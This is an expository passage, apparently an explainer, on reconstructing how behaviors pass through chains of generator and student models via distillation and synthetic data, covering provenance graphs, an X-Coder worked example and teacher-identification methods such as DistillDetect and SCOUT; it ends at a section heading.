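# Tracing a Model's Behavior Through Chains of Generator Models and Distillation

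## What a chain of generator models is and what tracing through it means

Language models learn partly from text that other language models wrote. Those earlier models had often learned from model-written text too, so a current model may be the last in a chain of several models. Tracing a behavior through such a chain means starting from something the last model does, such as declining to give medical advice, and working back to the prompt, written principle or human-written data where the behavior began, which is called its origin. A behavior that someone has a way to measure is called a trait.

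Suppose a developer puts a written principle, "admit it when you are unsure", into the prompt of an existing model, the generator, and has it answer 50,000 questions. A filter discards answers that are garbled or don't follow the principle, and the developer trains a new model, the student, on the rest. A year later, a second company uses the student as a generator and trains a third model on its answers. A hop is a step in which one model's outputs are used to train the next, so this chain has two hops.

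The second company may never have heard of the principle, and would probably not find it in the data. Developers usually leave the generator's instructions out of the training file because they want the student to behave as instructed without being given the instructions. In the distillation experiments of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), some teachers were given an instruction, but their students were trained on only the question and the teacher's response.

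NVIDIA built part of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, in much this way. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company reused about 45,000 safety examples from an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super. A generator had written the responses under a response policy matched to each prompt. NVIDIA used a translation model to translate the examples into six languages and back into English, then dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10 to 15 percent per language. About 135,000 examples remained for training. The reasoning text accompanying the answers discusses the safety guidelines, so in this case some of the policy's content does reach the student. NVIDIA also publishes training data alongside the model, so anyone can use that data to train the next model in the chain.

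### How one model's output enters another's training

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training text that a model generated. Alpaca is an early and much-copied example. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3 expanded 175 seed pairs of instructions and responses into 52,000 for Alpaca.

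Such data can enter at several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make a desired response to a given prompt more probable. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can be used at any of these stages to reduce the computing resources that training needs. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, which together hold far fewer numbers than W. The model then computes with W + BA.

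Another model can write the responses for fine-tuning, write or rank the pairs for preference optimization, or score responses in reinforcement learning. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated preference data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and also judged responses during its reinforcement learning. A judge can affect which sentences the student model learns to produce even if it writes none of the training text.

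In the final training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, more than ten teacher models, which NVIDIA had trained for particular domains, gave token-by-token guidance on text the student had written. An auditor who asked only which model wrote the training text would therefore miss all the teachers.

### Data links and weight links

A model can inherit from another either by training on the other model's outputs (a data link) or by starting from its parameters (a weight link). A lineage is a chain of models joined by either kind of link.

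Developers usually build a model in stages connected by weight links. In the Olmo 3 set-up that *WildTrace* (2026) uses, supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model, preference optimization starts from the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning starts from the preference-optimized model. Whatever the base model had learned, including tendencies that nobody measured, is present at the start of each later stage unless training has changed it. A data link is narrower because the student receives only what the teacher's outputs convey on the prompts the developer chose.

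Real lineages mix data links and weight links. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced part of the training data of Nemotron 3 Super to PrismMath, a set of mathematics problems and solutions whose generators include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model's weights on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. If Nemotron 3 Super shows a peculiar habit in its proofs, the habit might have started in R1 and passed through two data links. It might equally have started in Qwen and passed through a weight link and then a data link. Comparing Nemotron's parameters with Qwen's would do little to show which route it took, because both routes end in a data link.

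SYNTH, an open corpus of almost 80 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), is a documented example of the same mixture. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the developers first fine-tuned two helper models on material distilled from a frontier model. One helper, which writes questions, is a LoRA adapter on Google's Gemma-3-12B-base. The developers then ran the helpers at scale over passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and trained a family of new models, from 56 million to 13 billion parameters, on the output. Gemma and the frontier model are both ancestors of the new models, even though the new models share no weights with either.

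SYNTH also shows that a chain can have several origins, not all of them at the top. One is the Wikipedia articles, and another is a rule the developers wrote into the generation step, which says that a fifth of the questions should call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge because a confident answer would be wrong. *It's All Training* partly credits this rule for the finished models' factual precision, because the models decline to invent facts about things they do not know.

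### History, detection and cause

Researchers use "attribution" for three different questions. The historical question is which model, under which prompt, produced the training data. The detection question is whether an examiner can find a trace of a particular ancestor in the finished model. The causal question is whether the finished model would behave differently if that ancestor had been absent.

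Records answer the question of history. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, write the path that the records must preserve as

z → x → m → r → b

Here z is the source specification, such as a prompt; x is the training item generated from it; m is the manifest, the exact list of items in one version of a dataset; r is the training run that used the list; and b is the behavior observed afterwards. A chain of two hops joins two such paths end to end, since the first student's outputs become the items that train the second. A complete path shows where a cause could lie, but Chang and Zhu stress that it does not prove that z caused b. If an arrow is missing, several possible histories fit the stored data equally well.

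Detection relies on the model itself and needs no records. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared students with candidate teachers by their characteristic sequences of parts of speech. Students reproduced their own teacher's sequences more than those of other candidates, even after the researchers removed formatting markers that could have identified the teacher. This result is somewhat more hopeful than the position of Adhikesaven and colleagues, who hold that synthetic data generation, like filtering and rewriting, leaves little or no trace in a model's parameters. The two are partly compatible, because a teacher's style may be visible in a student's writing even when inspecting the student's weights would show nothing. A filter has no style to pass on because it writes no text. However, the students in that experiment were one hop from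 their teachers and trained under controlled conditions.

To measure how much an ancestor model contributed to a trait, we compare the finished model M with the model M′ that would result from rerunning the chain without the ancestor. If T(M) is the strength of the trait in M, the ancestor's effect is T(M) − T(M′). The definition must also specify what replaces the ancestor, because dropping its data may give a different effect from having another teacher answer the same prompts. Influence functions are meant to approximate such comparisons without retraining, by estimating how a model's behavior would change if a training example counted slightly more or less.

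In one comparison of this type, the SYNTH developers retrained their 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning text, keeping the number of tokens, the training steps and the random seed the same. Accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 9.1 points. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The result is good evidence that the reasoning text affects those scores. But the comparison covers only the last hop, so it doesn't show whether a different frontier model at the top of the chain would have led to different reasoning text or a different student.

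The three questions can have different answers. Chang and Zhu give a minimal case in which a trait survives but its source is lost. Two different sources generate exactly the same training item, and the stored record doesn't reliably show which one produced it. For the principle about uncertainty, this could happen if two generators both answer a hard question with "I am not sure". A student trained on that file hedges in the same way whichever generator wrote it, so no test of the student can reveal which one did.

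Complete identity is an extreme case, but ordinary data cleaning can also make teachers harder to tell apart. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate demonstrations of command-line work, then filtered out "identity leaks" and any response containing Chinese characters. The paper names its teacher openly and describes these steps as quality filtering. If it had not named the teacher, the filtered data would lack the most obvious clues to the teacher's identity but still contain the commands that teach the skill. Subtler marks of style might remain, but whether they were enough to identify DeepSeek would depend on how distinctive its style is among the possible teachers.

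Conversely, a teacher can be correctly identified as a model's ancestor but have no part in the behavior being traced. Suppose a student starts from a base model that already hedges on 30 percent of unanswerable questions. The developer trains the student on 10,000 algebra solutions from teacher A, and it picks up A's way of setting out a solution. Records and style tests both correctly identify A as an ancestor, but the student still hedges on 30 percent of unanswerable questions, as it would have without A's data.

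Experiments with known sources suggest that this gap matters in practice. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data, and compared methods for linking their behavior to particular parts of their synthetic training data. The methods whose scores concentrated most on the matching source were not always the best at finding data whose removal changed the model. The researchers therefore treat concentrated scores as supporting evidence about where to look and rely on retraining to show the effects of removing data. The size of this mismatch may be different in language models, but the same caution applies.

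### How common model-written training data is

No complete count of these chains exists, and the available counts measure different things. The most detailed comes from Adhikesaven and colleagues, who reconstructed the declared ancestry of four well-documented open releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. Of 1,654 verified dependencies, 350 were operations in which an upstream model or dataset shaped training data, for example by generating, filtering or transforming it, and only 28 were weight links. Between 75 and 82 percent of each release's dependencies came from outside the organization that built it.

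The longest chains in that audit have eight steps, but these pass through datasets as well as models. A dataset normally stands between a generator and its student, so eight steps probably correspond to at most four hops from generator to student. That is still longer than the chains in most experiments on inherited traits, although a few follow a trait for ten generations. The audit gives a lower bound because it includes only what developers disclosed, and the four releases were chosen for their unusually full documentation.

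Datasets show a similar pattern. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular datasets for post-training (the stages after a model's initial training on general text) and traced their ancestry, finding a network of 430 datasets joined by 971 inheritance links. They describe data made entirely from scratch as rare. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 steps, against 1.05 for general-purpose ones, so tracing a trait that came from mathematics data may mean searching more ancestors. But some of the links are mergers of existing collections and involve no new model output.

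Pre-training, like post-training, now uses model-written text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens of curated web data and synthetic data.

Some data links are accidental. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and corrected for the error rates of two AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. This figure cannot be read as the synthetic share of a training set, because it counts pages, including some that a model only edited, and because developers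 filter web data heavily before training. A developer who never asks a model for training data will still collect some model-written text from the web, with no record of which model wrote it.

Deliberate use of rivals' models has also spread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. The Reuters text carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes distillation moving from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, and notes that the practice is legal and prevalent elsewhere too. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual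 examples. The resulting model has a weight link to Qwen and data links to two OpenAI models.

The university researchers published what they did, but other developers have reason to be less open because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. NVIDIA names DeepSeek and MiniMax models among the teachers of Nemotron 3 Ultra. It is not known whether Claude's answers helped train those particular versions. If they did, Claude is an ancestor of Nemotron 3 Ultra two hops back, and NVIDIA's own records would not show it.

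## Reconstructing which models and prompts produced the training data

Tracing a behavior starts with drawing a graph of everything that went into the finished model. The nodes are models, prompts, filters and datasets, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first helped produce the second. A "generated from" arrow connects a training text to the prompt and model it came from. A weight link between two models is a single "initialized from" arrow, while a data link takes two arrows, one between the teacher and its generated text and one between that text and the student.

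An auditor works backwards from the finished model, listing the datasets it was trained on, identifying the models that wrote or filtered each one, and then doing the same for those models. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) drew graphs of these dependencies by hand for 15 model families. They ended a branch when they reached a website, a commercial service such as ChatGPT, another large general-purpose model, or an unnamed source. Their graphs contain 1,161 distinct artifacts and 2,778 links, and some artifacts are nine steps from the finished model. Alpaca's graph has 6 nodes and Olmo 3's has 681, but size depends partly on disclosure, and developers of closed models disclose little about their training data. Every graph except Alpaca's includes links from unnamed sources, even the graphs of models that their developers call fully open.

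The arrows need labels because a model that wrote answers can pass on different things than one that only deleted bad answers. Hong and colleagues use 13 fixed types. Adhikesaven and colleagues found the roles too varied for a fixed list, so they store a plain-language description of each link and the passage that supports it. They also separate direct dependencies, which affect the training data or weights, from indirect ones, such as a benchmark that led developers to prefer one recipe. Direct dependencies are the place to start when tracing a behavior.

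Ambiguous model names cause much of the difficulty. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" where the code loads one specific checkpoint, and two checkpoints with the same family name can have different training histories. Adhikesaven and colleagues record each link at the most specific level the evidence supports and leave the rest unspecified. Li and colleagues add a simple check to their graph of datasets, deleting any arrow whose source is newer than its target.

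The evidence for a single path is often spread over several documents. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models. An appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, a question-answering system, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found that ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude is therefore probably an ancestor of DR Tulu, though a default setting is weaker evidence than a log of the calls. Olmo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's license, but Hong and colleagues found Llama further upstream. Llama 3.1 had rewritten prompts in the Big-Math dataset, some of those prompts were reused in the OpenThoughts3 dataset, and Olmo 3 trained on prompts from OpenThoughts3.

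Developers can train a model on another model's outputs without knowing it. Hong and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, in which the company noticed the model repeating hallucinations that Claude 3 had written. The behavior was distinctive enough for Anthropic to trace it to Claude 3 outputs that the company had inadvertently scraped from the web.

### A worked example: X-Coder

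X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B is a model for competitive programming, in which contestants write programs that must pass a set of tests. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that several reasoning models generated its training data, using prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. The model's developers, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), document more steps in the data's production in *X-Coder*.

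The pipeline began with 10,000 samples from TACO, a collection of real programming problems and solutions. GPT-4o extracted about 84,000 features from them, such as "binary search", and expanded these into about 583,000. Next, o3-mini selected compatible features and used them to write new problems in the style of three contest websites. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model wrote candidate solutions, about eight per problem, and R1 also wrote test inputs.

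Because these invented problems had no answer key, the developers ran all the candidate solutions on each test input and took the most common output as correct. They then chose the candidate with the best score on half of the tests, giving harder tests more weight, and checked that it also did well on the other half. Finally, they had GPT-5 attempt the problems and discarded the roughly 36.9 percent on which it passed no tests. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting data raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 16.4 to 59.4 percent.

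Two other public pages give details about the last step. *X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B* (2026), a summary by the hosting company Featherless, lists Qwen3-8B-Base as the model's starting point. The project's README, *X Coder*, contains a recipe for repeating the training.

| Arrow | How the link arose | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| TACO samples → features | GPT-4o-0513 extracted and expanded them | Good: dated model version and published prompts |
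| Features → problems | o3-mini wrote the problems | Good, but without a dated model version |
| Problems → candidate solutions | DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 wrote them | Good for the dataset as a whole |
| Candidate solutions → chosen solutions | Voting and test scores selected them | Good: published procedure |
| Problems → retained problems | GPT-5 filtered them | Good, but without a dated model version |
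| Chosen solutions → X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | Partial: the exact file is uncertain |
| Qwen3-8B-Base → X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B | Initialization | Good: Wu and colleagues and Featherless agree |
| Earlier models → the generators | Unknown | None in the X-Coder documents |

The uncertain arrow matters most for a search of the training data. Wu and colleagues report 200,091 training entries, but they also mention a 240,000-item dataset in an appendix, and the README's recipe downloads a file called X-Coder-SFT-376k. The 376k file may be an earlier or fuller release, so an auditor who searches it could find text that was not used to train this checkpoint.

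Five other models shaped the data, but the documented chain has only one distillation hop. The features GPT-4o listed went into o3-mini's prompt, and o3-mini's problems went into the prompts of R1 and Qwen3, but none of these steps changed a model's parameters. Training happened only at the end, when the developers trained the student to predict the solution given the problem, so the student never learned to imitate o3-mini's prose. R1 and the large Qwen3 model are the more likely sources of any verbal habit in its reasoning, though unusual skill at one family of algorithms could come from GPT-4o's features or o3-mini's problems.

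Qwen appears twice in the graph, as a teacher and as the source of the starting weights, so the student could have picked up a habit typical of Qwen models from either one. The reconstruction goes no further back than the teachers. Wu and colleagues say that their claim to use only synthetic training material does not extend to "the whole provenance chain", because the teachers may have learned from real programming problems.

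The graph describes the dataset as a whole, so an auditor would need a label on each row to find out whether R1 or Qwen3 wrote a particular solution. Even that label wouldn't show how the other model affected which solutions were kept. The two models voted together on the correct outputs, so a solution by R1 may have been kept partly because Qwen3's solutions agreed with it.

### When nobody stored the "generated from" link

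Chang and Zhu argue that a missing label of this kind can make attribution impossible, no matter how good the method is. They use a case in which two sources generate the same training item. In history A, source z generated item x. In history B, source z′ generated x, and someone later attached the name z to it without recording what the label meant.

An auditor now asks whether z contributed to a behavior b through x. It may have done so in history A but cannot have done so in history B. The stored records of the item, dataset version, training run and behavior are identical byte for byte in both histories, so any score calculated from them is the same for both and must be wrong about at least one. Even a perfect influence function would not help, because it would measure how much x affected b, not where x came from.

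The argument is sound, but its practical force depends on how likely two sources are to produce the same text. If the auditor can still run the candidate generators, the text itself is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

P(z | x) / P(z′ | x) = [P(x | z) / P(x | z′)] × [P(z) / P(z′)]

The first ratio on the right compares how probable the text was under each source, and the second compares how plausible the sources were beforehand. For a short answer such as "I am not sure", the first ratio may be close to 1, so the text gives little evidence of its source. By contrast, the solutions in X-Coder's training data average more than 17,000 tokens, and two different models would almost never write the same one. Prompts are probably harder to tell apart than generators. A model could give very similar answers to most questions whether it was told to "admit it when you are unsure" or to "avoid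 stating falsehoods".

Chang and Zhu also examined how much of the history survives in practice. With access to internal records, they audited a private pipeline that generates Japanese speech about the handover of care between staff. People wrote 32 initial scenarios, models turned them into notes, fact checklists and spoken dialogue, and speech software rendered the dialogue in several voices. The audit had five passes:

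1. Check that every item has an identifier and its required fields.
2. Join each item's source, text, target note, facts and audio.
3. Establish who or what produced each quality signal, and what effect the signal had.
4. Check the dataset versions for wrong counts and for scenarios shared between training and test data.
5. List the stored information about generation, access and licenses.

The only gap in the first two passes was one empty field. All 113 items in the review set, about an hour and a half of audio, had linked recordings, transcripts, notes and checklists. In the third pass, Chang and Zhu found that similar-looking marks had different meanings. An automatic speech-recognition alert was only a warning, so flagged clips stayed in the training data, but clips marked as having a deliberately planted error had to be left out. An auditor who treated both marks as "low quality" would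 be wrong about which clips the model had trained on.

The fourth pass established a complete path from dataset to training run to behavior. Two dataset versions, of 221 and 313 clips, had no scenarios in common between their training and test portions, and the smaller was an exact subset of the larger. Two training runs had used the same 182 clips, and their stored outputs matched the 39 test clips exactly.

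The gaps were in the records of upstream sources, which identified generators by general aliases that a provider can redirect to a new version, rather than by dated snapshots. Individual clips had no record of which speech software or code version had made them, and one checking prompt had no version number. Later clips also lacked a record of the speech-recognition check. Chang and Zhu conclude that exact attribution to upstream sources is not yet possible for this pipeline. This is one small speech pipeline, but the gaps are not specific to speech. X-Coder's documentation also lists o3-mini and GPT-5 without a date.

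Most of the remedy takes little work if the developer applies it when generating the data. For each item, Chang and Zhu recommend storing a hash (a short digital fingerprint), the source and selection rule, the versions of the generator, prompt and code, the sampling temperature, and whether the item passed the filters. They also recommend giving each relation its own label, so that "generated from" is not later mistaken for "reviewed as" or "matched to".

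### Identifying the generator from the text alone

When the link between training data and its generator is missing, an auditor can try to infer the generator from the wording. Some developers watermark their models' text for this purpose, but even without a watermark, models differ in how they typically write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so much of the identifying information is in the choice of words.

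Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. This suggests that text would be a poor substitute for the version records missing from the speech pipeline, although the test compared model sizes rather than dated versions. Text should work better for distinguishing models from different families, such as R1 and Qwen3 in X-Coder's data.

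Both the classifier and its pool of candidates need to suit the text being traced. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this with passages about financial risk from seven generators. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs identified the generator of an original passage 98.7 percent of the time. Armstrong then had other models rewrite the passages in four ways. Two were ordinary paraphrase and translation into another language and back. In "style transfer" the rewriter imitated the risk sections of companies' annual reports, and in "generic evasion" it tried to make the source hard to identify.

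| Text | Word classifier | Transformer classifier | Character classifier, trained on originals | Character classifier, also trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | – | – |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| Generic evasion | 46.9% | 48.9% | 44.7% | 99.6% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 9.4% | 49.0% | 99.3% |

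After style transfer, the transformer classifier did worse than guessing among the seven generators, which would be right about 14 percent of the time. Generated text was still easy to tell from human text. The probability that a detector ranks a random generated passage as more machine-like than a random human one stayed above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting. That figure probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the human passages were paragraphs from annual reports and the generated ones were summaries. The detector may have picked up the difference in task as well as in authorship.

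In the last column of the table, where Armstrong included rewritten passages in the training data, the character classifier recovered the original generator more than 99 percent of the time. This changes how the other columns should be read, because it means that rewriting left plenty of evidence about the source in the text, but in a form that a classifier trained on originals could not use. This may also explain why Sun and colleagues still reached over 90 percent after rephrasing or translating their responses. Armstrong's classifier also did fairly well on a kind of rewriting that was not in its training data, averaging 95.7 percent, with a low of 83.4 percent for style transfer. But all four kinds of rewriting came from the same general set-up, so the classifier could still fail on text from a very different rewriter.

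### What rewriting between hops does to the trail

Developers often have one model rewrite another's output before training on it, as Llama 3.1 did with the Big-Math prompts. Suppose model A answers a set of questions, model B paraphrases the answers, and a student trains on the result. An auditor who has the training file but no records could probably tell that a model wrote it. A classifier trained on the unedited output of likely generators might correctly identify A about half the time. If the auditor knows that B did the rewriting, it is better to have B rewrite samples from every candidate and train the classifier on those.

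A wrong answer may also look confident. Armstrong tested a version of the detector that could return several possible sources when it was uncertain. After paraphrasing, it nearly always returned several sources or none, and it named a single wrong source for only 0.3 percent of passages. After style transfer, it named a single wrong source for 40.8 percent of passages overall and for 85.7 percent of one generator's passages. The rewriter was never among the possible answers in these tests. In a real investigation it might be, and a classifier that named the rewriter would be partly right, since the rewriter chose the words.

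Rewriting can obscure which model generated a text more than it weakens the behavior the text teaches. If A's answers admit uncertainty and B's paraphrases keep those admissions, the student can learn to hedge from text that no longer sounds like A. A rewriter can also keep A's phrasing but remove the hedges. An accuracy of 53.1 percent for naming the generator therefore does not mean that about half of a trait survives a paraphrase. An auditor also can't simply multiply such figures across hops, because Armstrong rewrote each passage only once. Identifying A from the outputs of the next model trained on the text is a separate problem.

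Armstrong also tested whether source information helps choose data for repeated training. In each of three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 160 passages and trained on 80 of them. One rule chose the passages that were hardest for the source classifier to assign to a single known source. The other chose those that were most predictable to a separate model. Under both rules, the Qwen model became steadily worse at predicting human-written financial text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose by 7.37 points per round under the source rule and 7.54 under the predictability rule.

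The difference was well within chance (p = 0.746), although fewer than half of the selected passages were the same. With five runs per rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so either rule could still have a modest advantage. The experiment was also a narrow test of the value of source information, because the current model had written every candidate passage. The source rule could favor text that looked less like the known generators, but it could not choose between passages from different models.

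## Identifying an undocumented teacher from a model's outputs

Armstrong's classifiers assigned a text to the model that wrote it. If the training file is missing, an auditor must work out which model's outputs the student learned from using only the student's own writing. The usual approach is to choose a set of possible teachers, called a candidate pool, then give the student and every candidate the same prompts and compare their outputs.

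Comparisons of this kind test whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. Testing whether it was derived from another model's weights requires a different method, such as the one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which queries two models and checks whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models usually are. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations it reported were correct, and it detected 80 to 90 percent of the actual ones. If a student started from Qwen's weights and trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, this test should identify Qwen but would not be expected to identify R1.

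### Part-of-speech templates

Simple comparisons of the student's text with each candidate's text are a poor guide to the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The students learned to summarize texts, answer questions or follow instructions. A classifier that used only the similarity between student and candidate texts did barely better than guessing. They also tried picking the candidate that best predicted the student's text, on the theory that a teacher should predict its own student's writing well, but this failed too. Gemma, for example, was especially bad at predicting the summaries of a student trained on its outputs.

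Sentence structure was more informative. A template is a short sequence of part-of-speech labels, such as noun, verb or pronoun. "Let me check" and "Let me think" both become verb, pronoun, verb, so a template captures a habit of phrasing and leaves out most of the subject matter. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize each teacher by its use of the 50 most common four-label templates in the teachers' outputs, then applied the classifier to the students' text.

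The classifier picked the right teacher from five candidates 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Templates beat sequences of actual words on six of the seven datasets. The paper's prose and its results table disagree by up to eight points on three datasets, but templates do better on most datasets either way. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies are far from perfect. The classifier also has to choose one of the five candidates, so it will name the wrong teacher when the real one is not among them.

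### DistillDetect: comparing the student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues call their method DistillDetect. It needs a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the student from before the distillation step. It also reverses the direction of the comparison, measuring how well the student predicts text that each candidate wrote. The score for a candidate's response y is

f(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

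Here ℓ_S(y) is the student's loss on y, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token, averaged over the tokens in y. ℓ_R(y) is the same quantity for the reference checkpoint. A lower loss means better prediction, so a positive score means the student predicts the text better than its earlier version did. The auditor averages the scores over about 200 prompts and names the candidate with the highest average.

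The subtraction is needed because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose candidate A writes short, formulaic answers, on which the student's loss is 0.60 and the reference checkpoint's is 0.65. Candidate B writes long, unusual answers, on which the losses are 1.10 and 1.50. The student's loss alone would suggest A. But the scores are 0.05 for A and 0.40 for B, so DistillDetect selects B, because B's text became much easier for the student to predict between the two checkpoints.

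In a controlled test, Rawat and colleagues combined four small starting models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts to make 24 students, and trained each on about 1,000 teacher responses. They kept the 19 students whose mathematics scores had improved and added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of them. DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19, while choosing by the student's loss alone did so for only two. In a separate run with one of the starting models, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers. Identification also worked when the auditor's prompts were about programming instead of mathematics, so the auditor doesn't need to know the original training prompts. When the teacher had answered under unusual instructions unknown to the auditor, DistillDetect identified the teacher for only two of four students, or three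 of four if the auditor first showed each candidate a few of the student's responses as examples.

Rawat and colleagues then tested seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1, six from DeepSeek itself and one called s1.1-32B, against a pool of ten candidates. The method picked R1 for all seven. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. On one prompt set, R1's full responses averaged about 3,600 words and its final answers 225, so the students had learned mostly to imitate reasoning. Zero is worse than guessing, possibly because the other candidates' texts still contained reasoning, which R1's students predicted well. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so such a model could rank low in this test even if it was the teacher.

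Some candidate always has the highest score, so the auditor also needs a rule for deciding whether any candidate was the teacher. DistillDetect reports a teacher only if the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates is above a threshold. Rawat and colleagues tested this rule on each student twice, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. The threshold that worked best for the controlled students gave the right decision in 85.5 percent of their cases. The same threshold was right in 53.6 percent of cases for the R1 students, compared with 50 percent for always reporting a teacher.

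The threshold transferred badly because the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning, left such small margins that the full detection test detected it in only one of its seven students. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold for each R1 student using the other six, accuracy rose to 92.9 percent. But that requires several confirmed students of the suspected teacher, which an auditor trying to identify an undocumented teacher may not have.

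### SCOUT: working from current outputs only

An auditor often has no checkpoint from before distillation, so several recent methods use other baselines. DistillTrace, from *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), measures how much probability a candidate teacher assigns to the student's text and subtracts how much it assigns to text from several unrelated models. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation inference, tests one suspected teacher by training two groups of stand-in models. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning and the other from answers written without it. The auditor then estimates how often a model from the second group would match the teacher at least as closely as the student under audit does. This gives a clear error rate, but the auditor must already suspect a particular teacher and must train the stand-ins.

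SCOUT, which Jang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. It builds on part-of-speech templates and works in three stages.

The first stage builds a profile of each candidate. SCOUT tags the first 2,000 characters of each response, counts sequences of three, four and five tags, and averages the counts over the prompts, typically 200. Averaging reveals habits that one response might not show. In the mathematics responses, for example, Llama-3.3-70B kept writing headings such as "Step 1", Qwen3-8B kept writing "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B often left out the subject of a sentence.

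The second stage filters out patterns that every candidate uses about equally often. For each pattern, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of the pattern's frequency across candidates by its average frequency, then drops the 15 percent of patterns with the lowest ratios.

The third stage is calibration, which corrects for the fact that some candidates write in a generic way and so look similar to everyone. The calibrated score for student S and candidate T is

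Z(S, T) = average over prompts i of [d_i(S, T) − μ_i(T)] / σ(T)

where d_i(S, T) is the distance between the student's response to prompt i and T's profile. The term μ_i(T) is the average distance to T's profile from the other candidates' responses to the same prompt, and σ(T) is how much those distances vary over all prompts. SCOUT names the candidate with the lowest Z.

For example, suppose the student's distance is 0.28 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B, so A is closer. The other candidates are on average 0.30 from A and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.05 for each. A's score is −0.4 and B's is −3. The student is about as close to A as the other candidates are, but it is unusually close to B, so SCOUT selects B.

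### Twelve descendants of R1's students

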